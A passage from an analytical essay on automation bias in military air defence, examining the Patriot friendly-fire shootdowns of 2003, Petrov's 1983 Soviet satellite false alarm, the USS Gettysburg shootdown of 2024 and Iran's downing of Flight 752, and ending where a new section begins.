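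Other accounts describe a more deliberate human decision. Central Command's summary says the command centre ordered the launch, while a Center for Naval Analyses finding cited by Brookings says an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire. Hawley's version deserves more weight than a press summary because he had access to the inquiry's documents and explains the mechanism, but no public record settles the matter. The soldiers certainly believed the classification, but if Hawley is right, nobody knowingly decided to fire or followed a recommendation to do so, because the system could fire without waiting for approval.

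#### Why the new precaution failed

The standby rule added one human step and left the rest of the system unchanged, including the automatic mode and the false tracks. It also turned "ready", which had described the state of the launchers, into an order to fire whenever the system was in automatic mode with a target on the screen. The order still sounded like preparation, and at least one person who had to give it was not thinking of it as an order to fire.

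Information about the false tracks had not spread either. Riggs was with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion and saw missile symbols appear on its screens when there were no missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers there told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer was writing daily reports on the problem. A battery in Jordan had the same problem, and an internal Army report quoted by Riggs concluded that sharing that experience could have reduced the trouble elsewhere. Douglas also records that crews at Patriot sites in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw. White's father told Riggs that pilots' only warning was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

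An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the interception after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, which the public summary did not describe.

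#### Two crews that held fire

Riggs's sources also said that the crew of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18's track change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". They said the crew had orders to launch, but its officers waited and examined the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The operators' console displays such data, which would show whether a target is moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. The battery that hit White had the same display, but its missiles launched before anyone had looked at it.

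The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot down White's jet showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. According to Riggs, it had authority to fire in those circumstances. Its officers did not trust the system and held their fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Both cases belong with Petrov's in the bottom right corner of the table of four combinations. The evidence for them is anonymous testimony to one reporter, who had left the unit by then, but cases like these otherwise go unrecorded.

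After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to obtain permission against a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. This drawback never became apparent because no more ballistic missiles needed to be intercepted.

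### The Patriot Vigilance project

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, was worried by what he saw as operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". He asked the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had got into that position. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around the base and watching crews train. They called the work the Patriot Vigilance project.

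Vane was alarmed because two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, had hit friendly aircraft. (The Defense Science Board is slightly more cautious than Hawley about the other nine and calls one of them a probable success.) The 18% is a share of engagements and does not measure how often the computer was wrong. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is even roughly correct, the computer made far more than two wrong classifications, and crews declined to fire at nearly all of the false tracks.

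Hawley traces the shootdowns to design decisions made years earlier. Designers automated Patriot's functions without working out what the operators would still have to do or whether people could do it. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation, and Hawley's team called it "undisciplined automation". Operational tests then showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that operators would compensate for the errors.

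The 1991 Gulf War made matters worse because it seemed to be a triumph. The Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, in Hawley's words, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It had recorded some false alarms as hits, so operators could hardly learn from them to doubt the machine. On 18 January 1991 Patriots at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia fired at false targets, and a battery received credit for the first interception of a Scud missile. Most reports did not identify the false targets until after the war, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

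Hawley had set out the risks of automatic engagement in an unpublished 1992 paper. He writes that he failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training.

Training had meanwhile become narrower. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills", in which crews practised set routines and passed by completing them. Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat, as did their commanders. Douglas similarly complains that units concentrated on qualification exercises at the expense of their actual missions. For twelve years the officers who controlled engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of friendly aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its inquiry concluded that crews "trained to such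 a limited standard" should not be operating such a lethal system.

In Hawley's account, all this made crews prone to automation bias before anyone had fired a shot. An Army test in 2006 gives the argument some support. A different unit, using new Patriot software and a new arrangement for making firing decisions, still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Hawley judged that unit's training inadequate as well. The repeated errors suggest that the problem in 2003 went beyond a few individuals, but they don't show how much was due to bad training and how much to bad software.

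The project is better evidence about the Army than about the two crews. Vane did not want another examination of who did what, and Hawley says his team's causal model is broad and conceptual and does not analyze the operators' actions step by step. Vane had also named excessive trust as the problem before the work began. The team showed that the Army had created conditions in which automation bias was likely. Showing that this bias caused the launches would require evidence of what the operators looked at, ignored and thought at the time.

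### What it meant to defer

Automation bias works best as an explanation when there was evidence against the machine and time to find it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of either. They learned nothing new from the IFF query, the radio relay was slow, and the track's speed and height may not have helped, since the Tornado had flown enough like a missile to meet the criteria for one. Their remaining option was to wait, which their training discouraged. A crew without automation bias, following the same instructions, might well have fired too.

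McCarthy, who set out to explain decisions rather than assign blame, suggests instead that the crew wrongly believed Mode 4 was enough to identify a friendly aircraft. Even careful people can act on a false belief about their equipment, and they need better information rather than the different habits needed by people who have stopped checking. However, McCarthy infers the crew's belief from the circumstances and does not quote them.

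The case for automation bias looks stronger with the F/A-18, because another crew made a useful check that was available on the console, although that crew was further back and had more time. The battery that hit White saw a missile apparently seconds from landing on its own position. It had seen plenty of false tracks before, and Riggs's sources said that this one resembled none of them. That does not sound like a crew that believed whatever was on the screen, since it had learned to discount one kind of false track before it met another that other radars seemed to confirm.

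Their behaviour the next day supports the same conclusion. Officers who had trusted one missile symbol refused, without any retraining, to trust fifteen. Their trust had evidently depended on what they knew about the system, and they lost it when they learned what the system had done. They may simply have become afraid to fire, in which case a real missile among the fifteen would have got through.

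Kahn and colleagues treat training, procedures and policy as the sources of automation bias in the Patriot force, which narrows the disagreement. The crews were biased if the term includes a habit that an organisation drills into people, but nobody has shown a flaw in how they weighed evidence. Hawley uses the word to include trained habits. He counts overreliance on automation as a major contributor to both losses and maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

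Whether the crews were wrong to trust the system depends on what they could have known. The Army had test results showing that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not. The crew's decision to defer to the computer is therefore easier to defend than the policy of deferring to it.

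## False alert, doubted: the Oko warning of 1983

Stanislav Petrov knew far more about his system's faults than the Patriot crews knew about theirs. He was an engineer, and Chatham House notes that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. He was covering for a sick colleague on the night the system reported an American attack.

Almost everything we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed, when he knew that his decision had turned out well. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig (2025) calls the documentary evidence on such events "virtually nonexistent".

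### What the satellites looked for

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes long, narrow orbits that took each Oko satellite from about 600 kilometres above the earth to nearly 40,000. A satellite moves slowest at the top of such an orbit, so it spent hours at a time high over the northern hemisphere. From there it viewed the American missile fields near the edge of the earth's disc, at a grazing angle. One satellite could observe them for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four, and seven were working in September 1983.

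*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the grazing angle reduced false alarms in two ways. Once a missile had climbed high enough, its exhaust stood out against black space, whereas the early Oko sensors could not pick out a missile against the earth's surface. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow also had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and water vapour and carbon dioxide in that air absorb infrared light at the wavelengths that rocket exhaust emits most strongly. The same air hid a missile for the first minute or so of its flight, until it was at least ten kilometres up, so the designers accepted later detection in return for fewer false alarms.

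Each satellite sent its pictures to the computer at Petrov's command centre, Serpukhov-15. Smaller telescopes on the satellite gave the operators a view they could check by eye, but only as an auxiliary channel. The designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made the assessment, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs.

### How sunlight could look like a launch

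Forden, Podvig and the Patriot critic Postol tried to reconstruct what Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, detected. It was near the top of its orbit, above a dark northern Europe. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, was beyond the edge of the night, with the sun on its far side. They assumed there were scattered clouds high above the base.

Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one observer. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors and sent much more light towards the satellite. Because the clouds were high, this light also missed most of the air that would normally have absorbed it. The sensor would have registered a bright patch of infrared where a missile's exhaust might appear, and the computer classified it as a launch. As other clouds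 began to reflect sunlight in the same way, the number of reported launches rose.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, and they infer the clouds rather than document them. They also describe a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom to the sun. This cannot be literally true, because shortly after midnight in Moscow it is early afternoon in Montana, and the September sun is well above the horizon. The three were probably aligned only in compass direction, which would still allow a strong reflection.

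The general explanation has better support than the details. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, and RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out reflections had failed. The following year, the Soviet Union also added a satellite with a different view of the missile fields. If the explanation is right, the sensor detected real infrared light and the computer misclassified it. The error would then be more like the one that led to the loss of the Tornado, where the data were sound, than like the false track that Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18.

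### The night of 26 September

The first hours of Petrov's 12-hour shift were quiet. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch" in red. The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov told the BBC that at first he could not move (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013).

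His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The visual check did not confirm a launch. Petrov telephoned the command centre above his own and reported that the alarm was false. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), he decided less than five minutes after the alert began, and his judgement was largely a guess.

Some accounts leave out Petrov's telephone call. In the Arms Control Association version, he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article first states that he decided not to report the launches, then describes his call to headquarters about a malfunction. Podvig's version, in which Petrov reported the alert and called it false, is the one that fits Petrov's own description of the call.

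Petrov then had to wait. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded, so he knew he had been right. His superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. Thirty years after the event he put the odds that night at 50-50 and said he had never been sure.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning was the number of missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." His training had taught him to expect hundreds, because an American first strike would have to destroy the Soviet missiles before anyone could fire them. Five missiles could destroy few of them and would invite retaliation from the rest. The low number was strong evidence of a false alarm, since a fault could easily produce five apparent launches and a planned first strike would almost certainly involve more.

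The low missile count was weaker evidence against other kinds of attack, such as an unauthorised launch or a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Soviet leaders were worried about a strike on the leadership, according to Chatham House. The count might also not have been final, since it had gone from one to five within minutes. It could also have differed from the number of missiles in the air, because nobody had required the warning system to detect isolated launches and Oko was not designed to see missiles fired from submarines.

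The argument also works only against small false alarms, because an officer who judged by the number of missiles alone would believe a large one. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles. A false alarm of that size happened in 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack.

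Petrov also knew that Oko was new. The military had formally accepted it for service only nine months earlier, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life. Oko also had a history of software problems. Podvig found that alarms reached the General Staff, the top military command, with some regularity, and none had turned out to be an attack. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, but these failures are less relevant because a broken satellite misses launches rather than reporting false ones.

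This reason applies equally to every alert. An officer who relied on it alone would dismiss a real attack as readily as a reflection, which would make the satellites useless.

The high reliability rating made Petrov more suspicious. The alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real detection could have passed them all in the conditions that night. His doubt may have reflected expert knowledge, since he had worked on the computer and knew what its normal output looked like. But this reasoning is risky, because if a low rating would also have made him doubtful, no rating could have convinced him.

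The lack of visual confirmation is Petrov's best reason for doubting the alert, but it counts as evidence only if his crew could see. According to the BBC, "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles. Oko carried telescopes rather than radar, so these were probably the people watching the pictures. Chatham House reports instead that poor weather made a visual check impossible. Weather seems unlikely to obstruct a telescope looking for missiles above the clouds, which makes Podvig's version easier to believe, although glare could have hidden a real missile.

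The pictures came from the same satellite system as the alert, so they were not fully independent of it. But they let human observers repeat the step that the computer had got wrong, which was deciding what the light was. Petrov told the BBC that these observers were only a support service and that the rules required him to decide from the computer's readings. He trusted the pictures instead, so he was still relying on the system when he doubted its alert.

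Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first satellite's. Podvig mentions no such check in his account of the night, and a match would be surprising if the reflection depended on one satellite's position. The designers had several satellites watch the same area partly so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all at once. If the readings did match, Petrov rejected more evidence than most versions of the story suggest.

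#### Could radar have seen anything yet?

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) and Russia Matters both list the lack of ground radar detections among Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. It should not have influenced him when he made his decision.

These radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon, so they would have picked up a missile from Montana only after it had been in flight for some time. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave the leadership up to 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites extended this to perhaps 30. The radars would therefore have detected a real missile roughly 15 minutes after the satellites did. Petrov reached his judgement in under five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing even if missiles were on their way.

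The Soviet Union had also built radars that could detect objects beyond the horizon by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. They might in principle have detected a launch in time, but Podvig found that they never worked well enough to play a significant part in early warning, so a lack of detections from them would also have been little evidence against an attack.

About ten minutes after Petrov's call, the absence of missiles on the ordinary radars would have become good evidence that he was right. He may have later remembered this evidence as one of his original reasons for doubting the alert.

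### Was it a good decision?

Petrov's report was correct, but that does not settle whether he had good grounds for it. If the five missiles had been real, the system would still have been new, the number of missiles would still have been small, and the radars would still have shown nothing. Only the telescope pictures might have been different. The same reasoning could therefore have led him to dismiss a small attack, or the first few minutes of a large one.

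If Petrov had wrongly called a real attack false, the main loss would have been time. The radars should have detected the attack about ten minutes later, leaving the leadership with roughly the warning it had before Oko existed. In a large attack, the number of launches would have kept rising, and he could have phoned again to correct his report, whereas the Patriot crews could not recall a missile they had fired.

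The radars were an imperfect backup. The Soviet Union never completed the network (Podvig, 1994), so it relied on the satellites more than its planners had intended. Commanders who had just heard that an alarm was false might also have been slower to believe the next one. Whether to doubt an alert depends on how common false alarms are and how much harm each kind of error would do, but in this case the radars were due to reveal a wrongly dismissed attack within minutes.

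Petrov's decision was good on those grounds, though some of his reasons for it were poor. The small number of missiles reported and the pictures that showed none made a false alarm much more likely than an attack. His estimate of 50-50 was therefore probably too pessimistic, unless he meant only that he had felt unsure. If he really thought the odds were even, the accurate report would have been that he could not tell whether the alert was real.

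Petrov may not have been as disobedient as the popular story suggests. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions, but Forden and colleagues write that his centre had the job of validating the satellites' warnings, which implies that he was allowed to reject them.

Petrov believed that the other duty officers, who were professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm, but an earlier incident suggests otherwise. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the rest recognised the order as a mistake.

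### How close it came to war

In the popular account, Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war. The BBC states that Soviet protocol was to answer an attack with a nuclear strike, and that such a strike would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig accepts Petrov's account of the night but disputes this conclusion, saying in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that "nobody would've pressed the button."

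His argument rests on the steps that would have had to follow the alarm. Petrov's centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. The alarm appears to have gone up this whole chain automatically, so Petrov could not have withheld it. Forden and colleagues had already suspected this in 2000, because in Petrov's account the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information.

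If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have issued a "preliminary command" to connect the channels needed to send a launch order. In peacetime the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out such an order. After the preliminary command, the leadership could have ordered a launch only once the General Staff had confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

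In the late 1960s the Soviet Union considered launching on warning alone, but chose instead to build forces that could survive an attack and then retaliate. By 1983 it was moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but Podvig maintains that such a launch also depended on detecting explosions first.

An earlier false alarm supports him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The program simulated a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody had begun the launch procedure.

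Podvig's case is stronger on procedure than on what frightened leaders might have done. He relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and he acknowledges that launching on warning was technically possible. The autumn of 1983 was also unusually tense. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner after mistaking it for an American spy plane, killing 269 people. Chatham House concludes that the false alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war. Yet it accepts that the Soviet Union planned to launch under attack rather than on warning, and it does not explain how a false report of five missiles could have met that condition.

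Even if Podvig is right about the procedure, Petrov's report mattered. The levels above him were a weaker safeguard than one might expect from their number. Until the radars could detect something, his superiors depended on the same satellites, and his crew had checked both the equipment and the pictures. If he had confirmed the attack, each level would have passed on the computer's mistake with his endorsement. They could still have waited for the radars, but they did not have to do so before issuing the preliminary command, and Podvig describes the threshold for issuing it as "not prohibitively high".

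That command would have removed a safeguard without launching anything. It would also have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Petrov's report made the command less likely, but nobody can say by how much, since Podvig expects that someone higher up would have recognised the false alarm anyway.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project essay concludes that we do not know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent, and Petrov did not know either when he made his decision.

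## Incidents and objections that strain the classification

The table of four combinations best fits cases where a machine displayed information and people then followed or rejected it. Two later shootdowns fit it less well. On the cruiser USS Gettysburg, the problem was information missing from the screen. Near Tehran, a person had introduced the error hours before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

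### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile the ship fired destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

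The Gettysburg belongs to the same class as the Vincennes, but The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes it as the first of the class to go through a modernisation that included major air-defence upgrades. Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly were still unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16, the radio network connecting the ships and jets, had been deteriorating for weeks. On the evening of the shootdown, it went down for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the jet was hit. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF system intermittently displayed stale information, left out replies in an encrypted military mode, or failed to match its replies with the tracks that ships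 share.

Sailors had noticed these faults, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. People on the ship also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown". The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

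"Unknown" was accurate, but how much the crew could infer from it depended on whether the IFF system was working. The operators read it as if the system were working. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working system gets a reply from 19 out of 20 friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, which makes it strong evidence of a missile. If the system is down, neither one replies, so silence is not evidence either way.

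On this reading, the Gettysburg belongs in the bottom left corner, because the system's output was wrong in leaving out a friendly identification and the crew followed it. It is an odd fit, though, because the usual error of omission is a failure to act when no warning comes, whereas this crew acted when no reassurance came. A missing IFF reply also contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003, but there the fault was probably in the aircraft, and Patriot had positively classified the track as a missile. In the published accounts of the Gettysburg, the crew themselves decided that the jets were missiles.

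The crew also seems to have overlooked accurate information. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that people across the carrier strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. To that extent the case resembles the Vincennes, but it is hard to say how closely, because the Navy heavily redacted the report before releasing it and the press accounts do not list the data points. Some of the usual data were also limited that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the launches, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

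#### The verdict against the captain

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options, and that his team had been unable to help him when he lost track of the situation. But they held that he could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his crew's lack of proficiency. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology.

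That criticism is fairer when applied to the ship as a whole than to the operators on watch. People can discount a faulty system only if they know about the fault, and the sailors who knew had not told the ones who took over. The captain also had little chance to practise with the carrier. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and it had no part in planning that day's strike on the Houthis.

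The Navy's own short account leaves out the equipment, although senior officers told reporters on the day of its release that the IFF trouble came partly from software and affected ships across the fleet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up when a superior is making a mistake) and a lack of cohesion in the group. A reader relying only on that summary would put the Gettysburg in the top right corner, as a case of a crew misusing good equipment.

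### Flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected a counterstrike. The unit, a mobile Tor-M1 system of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, had reached its position west of the city around midnight.

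A radar on a vehicle measures direction relative to the vehicle, so the crew has to align the system with north again after each move to get correct compass bearings. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, in *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), found that the Tor crew had made a mistake in this step, which added 107 degrees to every direction the operator saw. (Iran's final report, the following year, put the error at 105 degrees.) Flight 752 was south-east of the unit, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but appeared at 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west. Its north-westerly course of 309 degrees appeared as 56 degrees, roughly north-east. (The report's text says 52, but Janes noticed that its map says 56.) An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like something flying towards Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

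The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 local time. About 25 seconds later he tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Some 20 seconds after that he fired, although Iran's procedures forbade him to do so without an order. He fired again half a minute later. The Iranian investigators describe a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed message, the misidentification and the unauthorised launch. They write that nobody would have targeted the aircraft if any one of these had not happened.

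Most of this account comes from the Iranian government, which has an obvious interest in how the shootdown is explained. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, and bulldozers were clearing the crash site within hours. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which drew on classified intelligence, supports part of the Iranian account. Its forensic team judged the misalignment likely and consistent with the unit's technical specifications. The team had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without approval, but could not confirm that he had tried to send the message.

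The Canadian team also insisted that the misalignment "on its own should not have resulted in the shoot-down". The excerpt *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* says that such an error should have been obvious to the unit's immediate command. This is plausible, because nine flights had left the airport that morning before Flight 752 and 21 had landed. If the unit was tracking them, the error would have shifted each one by the same angle, and the airliners would have appeared to take off and land where there was no airport.

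#### Does a setup error make the machine wrong?

The output was wrong, because the operator had a false bearing and a false course in front of him when he had to decide. That is a more useful test than where the error began. The radar apparently measured what it was built to measure, and the false bearing came from a person who had skipped or botched a step. But if a human origin were enough to clear the machine, no machine would ever be wrong. People also chose the criteria by which Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, and people wrote the program that failed to filter out sunlight for Oko.

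Only part of the radar data was wrong, however, because a rotation changes directions but not distance, height or speed. The radar should still have registered a climbing aircraft. The operator himself classified it as a threat. The Iranian investigators write that he was much more likely to misidentify the aircraft because he did not know about the error, but that he could still have recognised it as an airliner. Flight 752 thus combines false data, as with the F/A-18 over Iraq, with a human classification, like the "F-14" label on the Vincennes.

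The table has no category for the last step, in which the operator followed his machine and, if Iran's account is true, disobeyed orders to wait for permission. Those orders were a check on both his judgement and the radar, and would have worked even if nobody had discovered the misalignment.

The three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 cannot go into the table yet, because their cause is not officially established.

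### Judging after the event

One objection is that hindsight determines the labels, because everyone who fills in the table already knows how each incident ended. The rows do require hindsight, since whether an output was right depends on what the object really was, and people usually find that out only afterwards. It is fair to use later knowledge to establish a fact.

The classification does not need to account for how much harm followed. The Gettysburg's crew made the same mistake about two jets, so both engagements belong in the same cell, even though one jet survived because a missile passed behind it. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American drone, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, Business Insider reports. The incident does not count as "machine right" just because the malfunction saved the drone.

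Hindsight does more damage when investigators judge people. The Gettysburg's investigators measured the decision to fire against the "totality of information" available to the captain. By the time they wrote, they knew which few items had mattered. The captain had to pick them out during a night of real missile attacks, with a team that believed no friendly aircraft were still in the air. His decision may still have been bad, but judging it by that standard means assuming that someone had noticed all the available information.

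One partial remedy for hindsight bias is to rely on evidence that people recorded before they knew the outcome. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives an example from 1988. Three weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a report on the testing of Aegis and five other weapons systems. The auditors had finished their interviews in March, more than three months before the shootdown. They found that the Navy had tested Aegis at a site on land where it could not fire missiles, and that the tested version differed from the one at sea. In other trials, crews could roughly work out the direction, timing and type of the threats beforehand. These findings show that the Navy had little idea how crews would perform when surprised, though no one could have predicted from them that a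 sailor would misreport an altitude.

### The missing comparison

Selection is a harder problem to overcome. Incidents chosen because they went badly can't be used to calculate error rates, and even simple percentages depend on what the author counts. Ding writes that friendly-fire incidents made up three of twelve Patriot engagements in 2003, or 25%, while Hawley gives 18%. The figures differ because Ding includes the clash with the F-16, in which Patriot fired nothing, and Hawley does not.

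Selection also affects explanations. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the sustained fighting that included the Red Sea campaign, and the officers who briefed reporters said that the IFF problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers. Other ships presumably sailed with some version of the fault and shot down no friendly jets. An inquiry into the Gettysburg alone will find a faulty IFF system, too little joint training, a change of watch and an exhausting night, but to learn which of these made the difference, investigators would also have to study the ships that shot down no friendly jets.

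A single incident can refute a general claim and reveal a mechanism. The Gettysburg incident disproves the claim that a watch team will always notice when its IFF system stops identifying friends. The shootdown of Flight 752 shows that a crew can operate for six hours with its north reference off by more than 90 degrees. Both are reasons to look for the same weaknesses elsewhere, even if such failures turn out to be rare.

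### Where the machine ends and the people begin

People make software, so an error classified in the table as the machine's can equally count as a human mistake made years earlier. Ding builds a theory of military accidents on this point. He traces both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, which are in opposite corners of the table, to how the American armed forces acquire and develop software.

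The usual development method is the "waterfall", in which the customer and the contractor first settle the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Operators give feedback mainly at the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Awkward displays and weaknesses that only a user would have spotted therefore remain. Even faults found in testing may remain because it is too late to rework the design.

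Ding's plainest example is a Patriot failure from the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running long enough for the error to matter. Unlike the shootdowns, this was a failure to intercept, and the crew had no wrong classification to accept or reject.

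#### The argument applied to Aegis and Patriot

For the Vincennes, the evidence comes largely from Matt Jaffe, who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems, and he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but the display went to sea without the feature. Jaffe also recalls that after RCA sent the Navy its software requirements, the Navy came back for a single meeting of a few hours.

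The Pentagon's investigation of the shootdown mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA. Ding suggests this is because military operators usually staff such inquiries and prefer not to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment.

With Patriot, he points to faults known well before the war. Besides the misclassifications in tests, exercises had exposed poor IFF performance. The Defense Science Board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the IFF problem. Ding answers that by the time such faults appeared, the Army and the contractor, Raytheon, had committed to the design and left operators to cope with the remaining faults.

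The theory is most persuasive where a missing feature matches the error that occurred. If the coordinator on the Vincennes confused distance with altitude, an indicator showing that the aircraft was climbing might well have corrected him. It would not have helped a crew member who had called up the reused track number 4474. Ding describes the aircraft with that number as landing on a carrier, so the indicator would have confirmed the false report of a descent. That crew member needed an alert when Aegis reassigned a number, which Ding also thinks the developers should have provided.

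Ding's theory explains the Tornado less well. Ding argues that earlier advice from operators could have led to classification criteria that crews could adapt to the local threat. But as McCarthy argued, the crew could already have narrowed the criteria by hand. They lacked the training to think of it, and Ding's theory is supposed to identify the causes underlying such gaps in training. Ding concedes that the false track blamed for the loss of the F/A-18 would have been hard to discover during development. Soldiers in Kuwait had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, however, so the Army could have acted on them even if Raytheon could not have foreseen them.

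The argument also needs a comparison with successful systems, because if the American military developed most of its software by the waterfall method, systems with good safety records share that history with Aegis and Patriot. Ding recognizes this and includes one success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, engineers fixed it within 12 hours. The example is encouraging, but it covers only one operation and a scheduling program, not a system that helps decide whether to shoot down an aircraft. Ding also doubts that the approach would suit nuclear command systems.

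#### What the table can still do

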